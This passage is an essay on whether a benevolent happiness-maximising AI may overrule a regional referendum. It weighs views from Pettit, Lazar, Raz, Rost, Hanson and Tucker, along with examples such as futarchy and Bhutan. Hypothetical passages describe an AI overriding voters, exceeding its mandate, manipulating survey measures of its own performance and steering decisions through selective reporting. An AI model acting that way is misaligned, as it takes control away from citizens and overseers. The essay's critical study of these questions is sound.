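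The benevolent AI treats people as equals in one sense, because it counts a point of satisfaction the same whoever gains or loses it. It could publish this formula, which is as easy to understand as "one person, one vote". But people in the region disagree about whether adding up points is the right way to treat them equally, and some would give more weight to the least happy. The AI would have settled this disagreement for them, whereas a vote lets them settle it themselves and revisit it later.

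Christiano's argument is weaker against an AI than against a human ruler. A dictator may favour friends without noticing, whereas the AI has no friends or class interests, and in this example it makes no mistakes. It is also unclear whom the argument requires people to be equal to. In *The Perfect Politician*, Lechterman imagines an "algocrat", an AI that has read everything people have digitised and rules by its own judgement about justice and the common good. One reason to value democracy is that it avoids dividing people into superiors and inferiors. But the algocrat does not live among its subjects or enjoy privileges at their expense, and its subjects are all equally powerless. Lechterman therefore thinks arguments from social equality may fail against it.

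In practice, whoever owned the computers could change the AI's instructions and would therefore have far more power than anybody else. That is a strong argument against most AI systems that anyone might actually build. An objection to a perfect AI beyond its makers' control has to be based on something other than equality between citizens.

### The kind master

Philip Pettit thinks that a person can be unfree even if nobody interferes with them. The standard example is a slave with a kind master, who never uses the whip and lets the slave go anywhere and do anything. The slave is still unfree, because all this depends on the master's continuing goodwill. Pettit uses the word "domination" for being subject to someone who has the power to interfere at will, whether or not they use it, and he defines freedom as the absence of domination.

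By this standard, a benevolent AI that could overrule any vote dominates the region even in years when it overrules none. The AI that imposes B goes further than the kind master because it actually interferes. Pettit accepts some government interference. Taxes and laws need not dominate people who have, in a phrase that Rost quotes, "equally shared control" over those in power, but the AI's good intentions do not give people that control.

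Suppose, though, that engineers could prevent the AI from doing anything that lowers total happiness. The AI would then resemble a master who is physically incapable of cruelty, and the slave would no longer depend on the master's mood. That would remove much of what makes the original example disturbing, but the slave would still live by somebody else's idea of a good life. The people of the region would still have no power to choose A over B, for whatever reason, and Pettit demands that people control the decisions they live under.

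Other defenders of democracy think Pettit asks for too much. In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar, 2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that removing every possibility of domination is neither possible nor desirable. He understands liberty as protection from wrongful interference and from the risk of it. If the AI reliably does what is right, that risk might be very small, so liberty in this sense gives little reason to object. Lazar objects to a benevolent ruler mainly on grounds of equality and what he calls collective self-determination, people's power to shape the terms on which they live together.

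### Reasons that people can understand and challenge

Lazar asks what power of any kind is used for, how it is used, and who is using it. A cost-benefit calculation covers only the first question. To govern permissibly, a ruler normally also has to follow proper procedures and have the right to govern. Lazar thinks this right must come from the people through democratic procedures.

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, adds that a reasonably competent citizen must be able to tell whether those in power have authority and are following the rules. Lazar imagines a town that decides to appoint 100 litter constables. A computer picks them at random, notifies them in secret, and keeps no record. The next day, strangers start ordering people to pick up litter. Because they cannot show that the town appointed them, Lazar thinks that the town has failed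 to give them authority and that their orders give nobody a reason to obey.

A real example is Robodebt, an Australian system that automatically sent people notices to repay welfare benefits. Lazar reports that a class action revealed that the system relied on averaging people's income, a rule it should not have applied. For an explanation of this kind, people need to know which rules a machine applies, what data it uses, whether small changes in the data would reverse the decision, and which humans are responsible, but no one needs to understand every calculation inside it.

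The honest AI could meet much of this demand. It could publish its formula, its data and its prediction for B, and invite people to look for mistakes. But Lazar also requires that people can challenge decisions and replace those who make them, and here they cannot. They also did not authorise the AI. Lazar makes a similar complaint about the Oversight Board that Facebook set up to review its decisions about users' posts. The board's rulings often seem reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but Facebook's decision to create it gives it no authority to govern.

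A common reply is that accuracy matters more than explanation. Most people would take a drug that works better over one that doctors understand better. Lazar answers that medicine has three safeguards that governments often lack: researchers can test the drug in trials, patients have reason to trust their doctors, and doctor and patient both want the patient to recover.

An AI that maximises happiness might have evidence that its policies work, since it could try some of them in randomly chosen towns and compare survey answers. But the region's voters may not share its aim. They may also be unable to refuse its policies, whereas a patient offered a drug that doctors don't understand can refuse it and take one that they do.

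Lazar also thinks it matters that people understand and endorse the reasons behind what is done in their name. Someone who follows a horoscope in every decision and does well by chance is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices for good reasons. The comparison is a little unfair because the AI would do well reliably. However, the horoscope reader chose to follow the astrologer, whereas people would not have selected the AI's policies.

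John Tasioulas, a philosopher of law, suggests that the value of human judgement depends on the kind of decision. *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (Tasioulas, 2022) compares diagnosing cancer with sentencing a criminal. Patients may not care whether a machine makes the diagnosis if it is accurate. A robot judge, even one less biased than a human, would sacrifice the reciprocity between citizens who answer to one another for their decisions. Choosing between A and B looks more like sentencing, because it involves deciding what some people may do to others. Predicting B's effects is closer to diagnosis, and an AI could do that without making the choice.

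### Obeying in order to do better

Joseph Raz offers the most promising way to defend the AI's authority without appealing to consent. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argues that authorities exist to serve the people they govern. People already have reasons to act, such as keeping their children safe. In Raz's view, an authority is normally legitimate if people follow those reasons better by obeying it than by deciding for themselves. For example, a swimmer who obeys a lifeguard's flags is better at avoiding dangerous currents than one who relies on looking at the water.

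Raz's theory covers all the reasons that apply to a person, but an AI that aims at reported happiness considers only one kind. Suppose a woman in the region voted for A because she did not want to benefit at the expense of 200,000 neighbours. If that was a good reason, obeying the AI makes her act less in line with her reasons. Raz's theory could support an AI that served everything people have reason to care about, but it supports one that maximises life satisfaction only if life satisfaction is all that matters in choosing policies.

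Raz later added that on some matters, deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. Choosing a spouse is one example. Most people would not want to obey a system that made better matches than they did, though they might take its advice. Defenders and critics of AI rule disagree about whether politics is also such a matter, so Raz's theory alone cannot settle their dispute.

According to Peter's *Political Authority and Expertise*, Stephen Darwall objects that the theory itself does not distinguish clearly enough between expertise and authority. It may be foolish to ignore advice even when the adviser has no right to be obeyed.

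People also need some way of knowing whom to obey. In *Authority and Expertise*, Daniel Viehoff argues that citizens of a society with very different views normally either have no reason to make a policy of obeying experts or have reason to obey different ones. One person might choose the AI, another an economist and a third a bishop. No single expert would then have the authority over everyone that a government claims to have.

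### Rulers far cleverer than the ruled

Raz's approach requires people to judge whether obeying an authority has served them well. Rost argues that they may be unable to judge this if the authority is an AI far more capable than any human institution. Existing checks on power depend on what Rost calls cognitive comparability, a rough similarity between the minds of rulers and ruled. Legislators can question the head of a central bank because economists on their staff can help them understand the answers.

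Rost tests the idea on an AI with a limited role. It governs only a specified area, human institutions keep control of everything else, and they can suspend or dissolve its role, which they must also renew from time to time. Rost assumes that the AI at least tries to do its job, and then asks whether the arrangement meets six requirements:

- **Legitimacy:** it has a defensible claim to authority.
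- **Accountability:** it explains its actions and faces consequences for poor performance.
- **Corrigibility:** people can correct it or shut it down.
- **Non-domination:** people have effective control over its power to interfere.
- **Subsidiarity:** it decides only what institutions closer to the people cannot handle.
- **Resilience:** the rest of the system keeps working if it fails.

Rost finds failures of principle in four of the six. Better institutions might repair two of these by limiting what the AI may decide and by preparing for its failure. The other two are domination and what Rost calls the public reason problem, which is that citizens cannot assess justifications they do not understand. Rost thinks both will need new political theory.

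The public reason problem depends on distinguishing two reasons a decision can be hard to follow. People may lack the tools to see how an AI reasons, which better engineering might fix, or they may see all of its reasoning and still be unable to understand it because no human mind could. The second case differs from a judge's 200-page opinion, which is difficult but which a determined reader can get through.

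An AI's good record may not give it the right to rule. After it has changed a society for twenty years, people may have no idea what would have happened without it. The AI may also understand the happiness survey well enough to influence the answers, and it may be the only one able to tell whether they still reflect what people care about, so people would have to rely on the AI to judge its own performance.

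Checks on power normally support one another. If a central bank explains itself badly, it still has to answer legislators' questions, and politicians can appoint a new head. These checks can fail together when people cannot understand an AI's reasons, because they cannot evaluate its answers either and may not know when to replace it.

These conclusions depend on how the AI is superior. The argument is strongest against an AI whose policies work for reasons that nobody could ever follow. Requiring such an AI to use only arguments that humans understand would remove its advantage. But an AI could be much better than civil servants at estimating effects on happiness and still produce estimates that people can check afterwards. The prediction for B, for example, fits into a small table that anyone in the region can follow. Rost's test is also strict, since failing any one of its six requirements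 makes an arrangement inadequate, and Rost accepts that existing institutions do not meet all six perfectly.

### What a people would lose

Many objections to epistocracy concern the people who would hold power. Educated voters, for instance, come disproportionately from privileged groups and may share unnoticed prejudices. An AI need not belong to any group, although it can learn prejudices from its data. Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, argues that the most popular objections do not apply to rule by an AI that makes correct decisions more often than any humans, individually or together. Donahue therefore looks for an objection that applies to every form of epistocracy.

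According to the Collective Moral Achievement Objection, epistocracy (rule by those who know most), whether by humans or machines, gives a people too little opportunity to achieve morally meaningful things as a group. Under AI rule, individuals could still keep promises, care for their parents and give to charity, but some achievements require a society to act together. When voters support a party that promises free health care, and the party keeps its promise, they have done something for one another that none of them could have done alone. An AI might set up a better health service that made people healthier and happier, but the service would not be their achievement.

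When an AI chooses policies for people, it leaves them less to achieve themselves, and the more it gets right, the less is left. This objection therefore applies even to the best possible AI. The AI could not answer it by making people feel proud of policies they had no part in, because they would feel satisfied without having achieved what they were proud of.

However, AI rule would prevent a people's collective wrongs as well as its achievements. Democracies have fought unjust wars and kept slaves. Also, someone who becomes ill because voters rejected a good health policy gains little from the voters' opportunity to do better next time. Finally, Donahue's objection concerns how much opportunity a people has overall, and an AI that overruled one referendum would leave the region with plenty of other chances. The objection is therefore stronger against AI rule as a system than against imposing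 B once.

Lechterman reaches a related worry by asking what an artificial politician would lack, starting with skill. A chatbot called Alisa challenged Vladimir Putin for the Russian presidency in 2018, and developers in New Zealand built one called SAM for a similar purpose. Both could answer voters' questions, but an elected politician also has to manage staff, negotiate compromises, persuade colleagues and exercise judgement. Lechterman accepts that a more advanced system could conceivably do all this better than most humans, and AI agents have since taken over long, complicated tasks in other fields. A lack of skill is therefore a poor basis for a permanent objection.

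If an AI ruler, or "algocrat", had all the skills it needed, Lechterman thinks that instrumentalists, who value democracy for its results, would have to regard handing over power to it as a moral obligation. But people might still lack a connection to the laws they live under. Because the laws would not come from their own decisions, they might feel alienated from their society even if it served their interests well.

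Lechterman is unsure how much weight the objection from alienation deserves, since many people might accept some alienation in return for much less injustice. In a 2021 IE University survey that Lechterman cites, 51% of Europeans, more than 75% of Chinese respondents and 31% of British respondents supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. Those supporters might not feel alienated at all. Someone who always votes for losing candidates may also feel alienated under democracy. If alienation is only a feeling, it belongs in the calculation of happiness. It is a separate objection only if it means that people are actually cut off from decisions about their society, however they feel about it.

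Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, doubt that a people has a collective will waiting to be discovered. Individuals have opinions, but what they collectively want depends partly on how they are asked, including the wording of the question and whether they discuss it first. Revel and Pénigaud therefore think AI summaries of public opinion should help people make up their minds but should not bind them. Their doubt also applies to the defence that the AI is carrying out people's own will, which its defenders might say it has worked out from survey answers and other data better than a referendum could. That defence is even harder to make when the data are survey answers that do not mention A or B.

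### How much misery self-government may cost

Even if self-government is valuable apart from its results, bad enough results might outweigh that value. Few people would let voters starve a region by mistake when an AI could prevent it. Estlund thinks an absolute requirement of democracy probably appeals to few theorists, and compares the problem to paternalism. Adults have a right to make their own mistakes, but parents may stop a small child from running into the road because the child is not competent and the mistake would be serious. The parent's greater competence is probably not enough by itself, since a very wise adult has no right to run the life of a fairly sensible one. Estlund asks whether a large enough gap in competence could likewise override people's right to an equal say in politics.

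On that test, the case for imposing B is weak. Voters who chose A gave up a further gain of 70,000 WELLBYs, but this was not a disastrous mistake. The forgone gain comes to 0.07 points per adult for one year, about a tenth of the drop associated with losing a job.

The case for the AI is stronger when losses accumulate. If voters gave up the same amount every year for ten years, the total would equal that drop for every adult for a full year, though no single vote would look like an emergency. Voters also decide for other people, including children and those who voted the other way. Smokers who refuse to quit mainly harm themselves, while voters who choose a bad health policy harm patients who may have opposed it, so the comparison with paternalism probably understates the case for interfering.

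Lazar sets two limits on any such interference. A good enough result can make undemocratic power permissible overall, but it remains objectionable in some way, and people are still owed an answer for that. More importantly, the result justifies such power only if nothing less objectionable would achieve a comparable result. An AI that can predict a famine can warn people about it, and most of them would presumably vote to avoid it. So the case for overruling them arises only when they have rejected the warning or there is no time to ask them. In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar gives the example of emergency powers against a grave and urgent threat, and says that such cases should be rare.

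The region has time to hold another referendum, so the AI can publish its prediction for B and let people vote again.

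## Views in between: people set the goal, or the AI only advises

If the region votes again after seeing the AI's prediction, the AI is only advising. The region could also set higher life satisfaction as the goal and let the AI choose the policies. Both arrangements are meant to provide the benefit of good predictions without AI rule.

### Voting on values, betting on beliefs

In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2000) proposes futarchy, a form of government that separates choosing goals from choosing policies. Elected representatives would define national welfare and oversee its measurement, and betting markets would choose the policies, a job that might now be given to an AI. The idea depends on three assumptions: that democracies go wrong mainly because they fail to use information somebody has, that betting markets are better than other institutions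 at collecting such information, and that people can tell afterwards whether a nation has become rich and happy or poor and miserable.

Applied to the region, with happiness as the measure, it would work roughly like this:

1. The legislature defines welfare as average life satisfaction over the coming year, divided by ten so that it lies between 0 and 1.
2. Somebody proposes policy B, perhaps for a fee.
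3. An exchange opens a market in tickets that pay £1 multiplied by the measured figure. If satisfaction averages 7.62, each ticket pays 76.2p. If the region does not adopt B, the exchange cancels every trade in this market.
4. A second market sells the same tickets, but the exchange cancels these trades if the region does adopt B.
5. If the price in the first market is clearly higher, B becomes law.
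6. A year later, officials publish the survey results and the exchange pays out.

The cancellations are what make the prices useful. Traders in the first market get their money back if B is not adopted, so they only need to think about what would happen if it were. The price is therefore an estimate of welfare on the condition that B becomes law. In symbols, where W is welfare and Q is the status quo, the region adopts B when

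E[W | B] > E[W | Q]

Suppose satisfaction averages 7.5 and the region has just voted for A, making A the status quo. Traders who believed the AI's predictions would pay about 75.5p for a ticket under A and 76.2p under B. B would become law if 0.7p counted as a clear difference. It might not, because market prices are noisy, and Hanson accepts that most decisions are too small to show up in a measure of national welfare. He suggests using the market to judge a general rule for many small decisions, such as a rule for approving sports stadiums, or to judge each decision by a narrower measure, such as the welfare of one district.

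An AI could take part in futarchy without replacing the market, by publishing its predictions or placing bets. If it was usually right, market prices would move toward its predictions. Letting the AI choose policies directly would be simpler, but it would remove a check on its judgment. Under futarchy, a resident who thinks the AI is wrong about policy B can bet against it, and makes money if B is adopted and disappoints.

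Hanson reports that betting markets predicted the results of American presidential elections more accurately than opinion polls in 451 of 596 comparisons, and beat Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales in six of eight cases. The statistician Andrew Gelman replied in *Questions about Futarchy* (2005) that the first comparison is a little misleading, because a poll measures opinion when it is taken and is not a forecast. This objection doesn't apply to the printer comparison, but eight cases is a small sample.

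Gelman also asked why Hanson proposed to judge policies by national income when a government could poll people about their happiness. Hanson did not object in principle. His *Futarchy*, a short statement of the proposal, lists happiness among the things a better measure could include, along with inequality, health, leisure and the environment.

Futarchy gives the region's legislators several ways to stop B. They could write a large bonus for keeping A into the definition of welfare, and traders would then have to agree that keeping A raised welfare. Hanson discusses this trick using a road as the example. He suggests that courts might forbid it, and that if they failed, the worst outcome would be something like ordinary democracy. A more defensible option would be to subtract points whenever a policy leaves a fifth of the population less satisfied. It is hard to say whether that penalty is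 a value or effectively a policy, and futarchy depends on the distinction because it assigns values to voters and policies to markets.

Hanson's most useful safeguard deals with mistakes in the measure. A legislature may need months to correct a bad measure, and a harmful policy could become law in the meantime. He therefore suggests vetoing a policy if a market clearly predicts that it would do badly by the measure that will be in force a year later. Traders could then block a policy in advance if they expected it to appall legislators and lead them to change the measure. The same rule would suit an AI, which would have to predict both which policies would raise the measure and whether people would still accept the measure after seeing what it led to.

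### What central banks may decide

Many governments already set a goal and let unelected experts pursue it. *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* (Debelle and Fischer, 1994) distinguishes two kinds of central bank independence. A bank with goal independence chooses what to aim at and may decide, for example, that stable prices matter less than stable output. A bank with instrument independence chooses only how to reach its goal. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand had only instrument independence, because its contract with the government specified its goals. A bank ordered to make the money supply grow at a fixed rate would have neither kind.

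Britain adopted the same division in 1997. A committee of the Bank of England sets the interest rate, while the finance minister sets the inflation target of 2% (Fischer, 2017, *The Independent Bank of England*). Fischer says the Bank should not set the goal because goals in a democracy should reflect what society wants. An AI would be in the Bank's position if the law required it to raise average life satisfaction but let it choose how.

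But choosing instruments also involves choosing between goals. When inflation rises, a central bank has to decide how quickly to bring it down, and faster reductions usually lower output more. Debelle and Fischer calculated that in the first half of the 1980s, the United States lost about 1.8% of a year's national income for each percentage point by which inflation fell. Germany, whose central bank was one of the most independent in the world, lost about 3.6%. Debelle and Fischer concluded that a bank shielded from political pressure should not settle this trade-off alone. An AI that controlled taxes, schools, housing and health care would face far more trade-offs of this kind than a central bank, which mostly works with interest rates.

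In *Unelected Power*, Paul Tucker (2018), a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, considers when such delegation is acceptable. He denies that expertise is a good enough reason, because experts can publish their advice and let politicians decide. His essay in The Regulatory Review, *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, argues that the best reason is commitment. Politicians who want to be popular now may abandon a goal that almost everyone shares, while officials whose reputation depends on reaching that goal are more likely to stick to it. This reason applies to some policies for happiness. Treating depressed teenagers, for example, may bring most of its benefits after the next election.

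Tucker adds further conditions, which Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints in full. The table applies all seven conditions to an AI that has to raise life satisfaction.

| Tucker's condition | How the AI does |
|---|---|
| The legislature can specify the goal | Mostly met, though it must also say whose satisfaction counts and over how many years |
| Society's preferences are fairly stable and concern a major social cost | Doubtful: few people oppose happiness, but many would not put it above everything else |
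| Politicians have trouble committing to the goal | True of policies that pay off slowly |
| The instruments should work, and outside experts can judge them | Depends on what the AI can learn and whether others can follow it |
| No big choices about distribution or values, and no shift in political power | Not met if the AI may choose policies like B |
| The legislature can oversee the work | Only if legislators can understand it |
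| Public esteem keeps officials loyal to the goal | No obvious equivalent for a machine |

The condition about distribution matters most for B. Tucker thinks a legislature should keep some decisions for itself, such as those on taxes and social security. Fischer similarly argues that the legislature should decide on taxes and spending because governments often use them to help particular groups or regions. B makes 800,000 people more satisfied and 200,000 less satisfied, so under Tucker's conditions politicians would decide on it even if the AI's figures were perfect. The legislature might still give the AI a narrower task, such as testing which of several treatments for depression works best and dividing a fixed budget between them. Somebody would still lose a treatment they preferred, but the legislature could foresee that kind of loss when it wrote the law.

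### Whether agreeing to the goal means agreeing to B

If a law had already directed the AI to raise life satisfaction in the region, one could argue that the region's voters had agreed to B. Nobody who delegates a task can approve every step in advance. When a central bank raises interest rates, people who support its inflation target may dislike paying more for their mortgages, but they cannot say that the bank has exceeded its authority. A patient who agrees to an operation also leaves many decisions to the surgeon.

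However, the surgeon may not remove a second organ without asking just because the patient would be healthier without it. A government could raise average life satisfaction by opening clinics and parks, putting a mood-improving drug in the water, keeping distressing news off the air, or encouraging unhappy people to move away. A voter who had clinics in mind has not agreed to the drug, and may not have agreed to make a fifth of the region less satisfied for the benefit of the rest. The choice of means also involves values, so agreement to a goal covers only the kinds of means that people could reasonably have expected.

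Tucker's rule for emergencies would help here. If an independent agency finds that it has the legal power to do something its legislators never imagined, it should try to consult elected representatives before acting. An AI that is good at finding unexpected solutions would have to consult them often, and not only in emergencies.

Another problem with B is that the region considered it and said no. A specific refusal normally overrides an earlier general instruction. If an investor tells a broker to get the highest return but later refuses to buy shares in a tobacco company, the original instruction doesn't entitle the broker to buy them anyway.

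A defender of the AI could answer with the story of Ulysses, who told his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore him if he later begged them to let him go. People might similarly give an AI a mandate to hold them to their long-term goals when they are tempted to give them up. Smokers who want help quitting may welcome a tobacco tax for this reason. If the mandate was meant to work this way, perhaps the AI ought to ignore the vote for A.

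That answer would have some force if B's benefits took decades to arrive. But both policies in the example have their effects within a year, so impatience does not explain why people preferred A. Ulysses also knew which temptation he was guarding against, and his men untied him once they had passed it. A general law about life satisfaction is not aimed at a particular temptation and has no natural end.

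People therefore need to be able to take the mandate back. Tucker would have the elected assembly decide whether to maintain, amend or repeal an agency's powers, but he notes that laws in the United States are hard to pass and hard to repeal. In a system like that, most legislators might want to end the AI's mandate and still be unable to. A mandate that expires every four years unless the legislature renews it would avoid this, because doing nothing would end the AI's power. The region would also have to keep enough people who know how to run its taxes and services. If nobody could do the work without the AI, repeal would be disastrous even though it was legal, and the region would have come under AI rule without anyone deciding that it should.

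### An AI that learned from votes

An AI could also learn what people want from how they vote. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company DeepMind, tried this in an online game about sharing money (*Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, 2022).

In each round, four players received coins and decided how many to keep and how many to put into a common fund, which then grew by 60%. A rule called the "referee" divided the fund among them. One player always received 10 coins per round, and the other three received 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 each, depending on the game. If the referee divided the fund equally, a player got back only 0.4 coins for each coin contributed, so everyone was tempted to hold back, although the group would have earned more if they had all contributed.

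The researchers recorded people playing and trained neural networks to imitate their play and votes. They then used reinforcement learning, a kind of automated trial and error, to find the rule that won the most votes from these simulated players. Next they tested the rule on new people, added the results to their data and repeated the process. In the final tests, people played for real money, with ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, in varying order. They then voted for the rule they wanted to play under again. A rule's chance of being used in the last rounds equalled its share of the group's votes, so voting insincerely gave players no advantage.

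| Rival to the AI's rule | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Divide the fund equally | 66.2% |
| Return each player's own contribution plus its growth | 60.8% |
| Pay players by the fraction of their coins they contributed | 54.5% |
| A rule trained on simulated players who only maximised their earnings | 57.2% |
| Human referees, whom the researchers trained and paid £2 per vote | 63.3% |

The AI's rule mostly paid players by the fraction of their coins they contributed, so giving 1 coin out of 2 counted as much as giving 5 out of 10. But players who contributed less than about half of their coins got almost nothing. In the most unequal games, the AI's rule won 47.4% of the votes against the simpler rule of paying by fraction alone, and the difference from an even split could be due to chance.

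The rule trained on simulated money-maximisers favoured the majority in unequal games, giving most of the fund to the three poorer players. The richest player soon stopped contributing, and the whole group ended up with less. To win votes from real people, the AI had to keep the richest player willing to take part. That protected a minority of one, but only because the others needed that player's coins, and the 200,000 people who lose from B may have nothing the majority needs. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour majorities at the expense of minorities, and suggest building protections into what the AI aims for. They also say their results do not support "AI government", and that elected people should still decide which policies to put into effect.

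In a 2024 follow-up, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem*, Koster and others trained an AI to maximise players' total earnings instead of their votes. The AI outperformed simpler rules. The researchers then studied what it had learned and designed a similar rule that they could explain, which players preferred. People may care about understanding a rule as well as what it earns them.

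Other researchers have used AI to help people reach agreement. Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine", which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues described in *Science* in 2024, reads a group's opinions and drafts a statement that all its members might accept. People preferred its drafts to those of human mediators 56% of the time. In *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) introduce a handbook with chapters on using AI to support public debate and design voting rules. They warn that there is no established science for choosing which goal to optimise for a whole society.

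An AI that learns from votes would treat the referendum as evidence against B and look for a policy more people could support. An AI that learns from life satisfaction would treat the result as irrelevant unless losing the vote made people unhappy. The players in the game also judged the rules directly, after trying both, which people answering a life satisfaction survey don't do.

One weakness of voting is that, unlike happiness scores, it does not measure how much people gain or lose. Suppose a policy would, for one year, raise the satisfaction of 600,000 people by 0.01 points and lower that of the other 400,000 by 0.1. If everyone voted in their own interest, it would pass with 60%. But the gains would total 6,000 WELLBYs and the losses 40,000, so an AI that added up happiness would reject it.

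Learning from votes does not by itself make an AI democratic. Real people voted at the end of each game, and their votes affected which rule they got. If an AI instead put into effect whatever it predicted people would vote for, it would be ruling them without an election.

### Using happiness research without maximising happiness

Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer have done much of the research on which happiness policy depends, but they oppose setting policy by a happiness score. In *The use of happiness research for public policy* (2011), they complain that their field imagines a "benevolent dictator" who wants only to make people happy. Real politicians want to be re-elected and may manipulate any indicator used to judge them. Frey and Stutzer would use happiness research mainly to choose good institutions, then let people make their own decisions within them.

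Frey and Stutzer distinguish two levels of politics. At the constitutional level, people agree on general rules without knowing how these will affect them personally. At the everyday level, they know their own interests and compete under those rules. Research can help at the first level by comparing institutions. They cite evidence that Swiss people are more satisfied in cantons where they can vote directly on more laws, and that local control over decisions also raises satisfaction. Research can also show that people tend to overestimate how much they will enjoy material goods and underestimate the value of time with friends and family. Voters who learn this might decide to limit working hours for everyone, a choice each finds hard to make alone.

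In everyday politics, happiness research can estimate the value of things that have no market price, such as clean air or protection from floods. Politicians can use these estimates in their arguments, and voters can use national happiness figures to judge a government's record, as they already do with unemployment figures. *Happiness and public policy* (2020) similarly treats wellbeing research as an input to the democratic process that helps diagnose problems and compare institutions.

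Frey and Stutzer use compensation for car accidents to show that maximising happiness can settle a choice badly. After an accident, some victims quickly recover their former level of satisfaction and others never do. A court that looked only at lost happiness would give less money to the people who adapted well. Similarly, people who care a great deal about money suffer more from taxes, so a government might exempt them and tax everyone who minds less. Many people would think both policies unfair. Somebody has to decide whether adaptation should count, and that decision cannot come from the formula because the formula's result depends on it.

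Frey and Stutzer call it "a burlesque of individual sovereignty" to let people report their happiness while somebody else maximises the total. People may have goals other than happiness, such as freedom or a life that pleases God. An AI that followed Frey and Stutzer's advice would tell the region how each policy was likely to affect satisfaction, and perhaps which voting system had worked best elsewhere, but it would not choose between A and B.

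Frey and Stutzer's constitutional argument can also be used against them. Suppose people choose a general rule before they know which group they will belong to. Under B, each would have an 80% chance of gaining 0.2 points and a 20% chance of losing 0.2, an average gain of 0.12. Under A, each would gain 0.05 for certain. If they cared only about their expected satisfaction, they would prefer a rule that selects policies like B, and they might appoint an AI to apply it. Frey and Stutzer can answer that people also care about other things and would be unlikely to agree unanimously on satisfaction as the goal. But actual constitutions are not adopted unanimously either, so people who rejected their institutions could make the same complaint as people who rejected the AI.

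### Policy made with people

Advice about happiness can be undemocratic if experts alone decide what happiness means. In *Happiness economics as technocracy*, Singh and Alexandrova respond to Frijters and colleagues' case for judging policies by life satisfaction. They reject three assumptions they find in it: that policy should be based on each factor's net effect on happiness, that experts at the centre of government should run it, and that only people who do not value happiness could reasonably object. People who think happiness is very important may still not want a central office to calculate it.

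In Hear This Idea's interview *Anna Alexandrova on Measuring Well-Being and Alternatives to Technocracy*, the philosopher of science says that experts who find out what causes wellbeing and pass the results to policymakers are doing wellbeing "at people, not with people". Alexandrova also disputes the argument that wellbeing surveys let people define a good life for themselves, because the answers show officials how well people think they are doing but not what they think matters. A community may care a great deal about an injustice that hardly affects its average score.

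Fabian, Alexandrova and colleagues (2022), in *Respecting the subject in wellbeing public policy*, extend this criticism to most proposals for wellbeing policy, which they think take a planner's view of society, as conventional economic policy does. The alternative is to design the measure with the people it describes. Fabian, Alexandrova and another colleague tried this with Turn2us, a British charity that helps people in financial hardship. People who had experienced hardship worked with the charity's staff and academics to describe what it means to thrive in that situation. The charity could then judge its work by a description its clients had helped to write.

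This makes it more likely that a policy serves something people want, but it has drawbacks. A measure designed for people in debt may be useless for new parents or retired farmers, and a finance minister could no longer compare every programme in the same unit. Only a few people can take part in long discussions, and they may not be typical. The region would also still have to choose between A and B if different groups' measures favoured different policies. An AI could reduce some of these problems by talking to far more people than researchers can and letting them answer in their own words. But someone would have to combine their answers, which again means deciding whose concerns count for more.

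### Advice that is hard to refuse

Some people would doubt that an AI can "only advise" if almost nobody can check its advice. The region's legislators might formally decide every question and still approve whatever the AI recommends. If a policy fails, legislators who followed the AI's recommendation can blame the AI, while those who rejected it have to explain why, so even legislators with good reasons for doubt will tend to go along. After some years, the AI may in effect be choosing policy without anyone having voted to let it.

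The AI can also steer a decision before it recommends anything, by choosing which options to study and which effects to report. If it compares A and B only in WELLBYs, legislators will accurately be told that B is ahead by 70,000, and anyone who prefers A will seem to be against happiness. If the AI also reports, just as accurately, that 200,000 people lose under B and 800,000 gain, legislators have an obvious reason to hesitate.

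Hanson cites case studies in which governments used academic experts mainly to justify what they had already decided. A government could use an AI adviser in the same way, rewording its instructions until the AI supported the preferred policy. The government would then tell voters that an impartial machine had reached the conclusion.

To protect itself against both dangers, the region could pay for a second AI, from a different developer, to criticise the first, and publish everything either AI told the government. It could also require the first AI to make the best case for each option and show how the ranking changes when people value something other than satisfaction. These measures would not help much if legislators had no staff who understood the subject, so legislators need independent experts nearly as much when an AI advises them as when it decides for them.

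### What governments have tried

Bhutan, Dubai, the United Arab Emirates and Albania have each adopted something that resembles part of these proposals, but none lets an AI choose laws or taxes in order to raise reported happiness.

Bhutan's 2008 constitution directs the state to promote the conditions for "gross national happiness", which includes health, education, culture, the environment and good government. Officials screened draft policies by scoring them on about two dozen questions, from 1 for a harmful effect to 4 for a beneficial one, and a policy needed an average of 3 to pass. When the government considered joining the World Trade Organization, most of the officials involved favoured it at first. When they scored the proposal question by question, it fell well short of the pass mark, and most of them voted against it. The screening seems to have made them think about effects they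 had overlooked, as good advice should. But the scores were the officials' own judgements, and nobody surveyed the public about how the policy would affect them. The government also kept the final decision.

In Dubai, people who have just used a public service can press a happy, neutral or unhappy face on a screen. The city uses this system, called the Happiness Meter, to find out which services need improvement. It records satisfaction with a service, such as renewing a licence, rather than with life, so an efficient office could score well while carrying out a policy that makes people miserable.

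In September 2026 the United Arab Emirates gave its Cabinet 32 AI advisers. According to Khaleej Times' *UAE launches 32 AI Cabinet advisers to support government decision-making* (2026), they analyse policies and laws, assess their effects, look at what other countries do, make recommendations and follow up on how officials carry out decisions. The stated aim is a more efficient government with faster and more accurate decisions, not a happier population. The Cabinet also approved a separate system for issuing decisions with AI support, but the announcement did not specify how much of each decision a minister must make personally. Voters do not elect the Cabinet, so the advisers could leave every decision to humans without giving the public any more say in policy.

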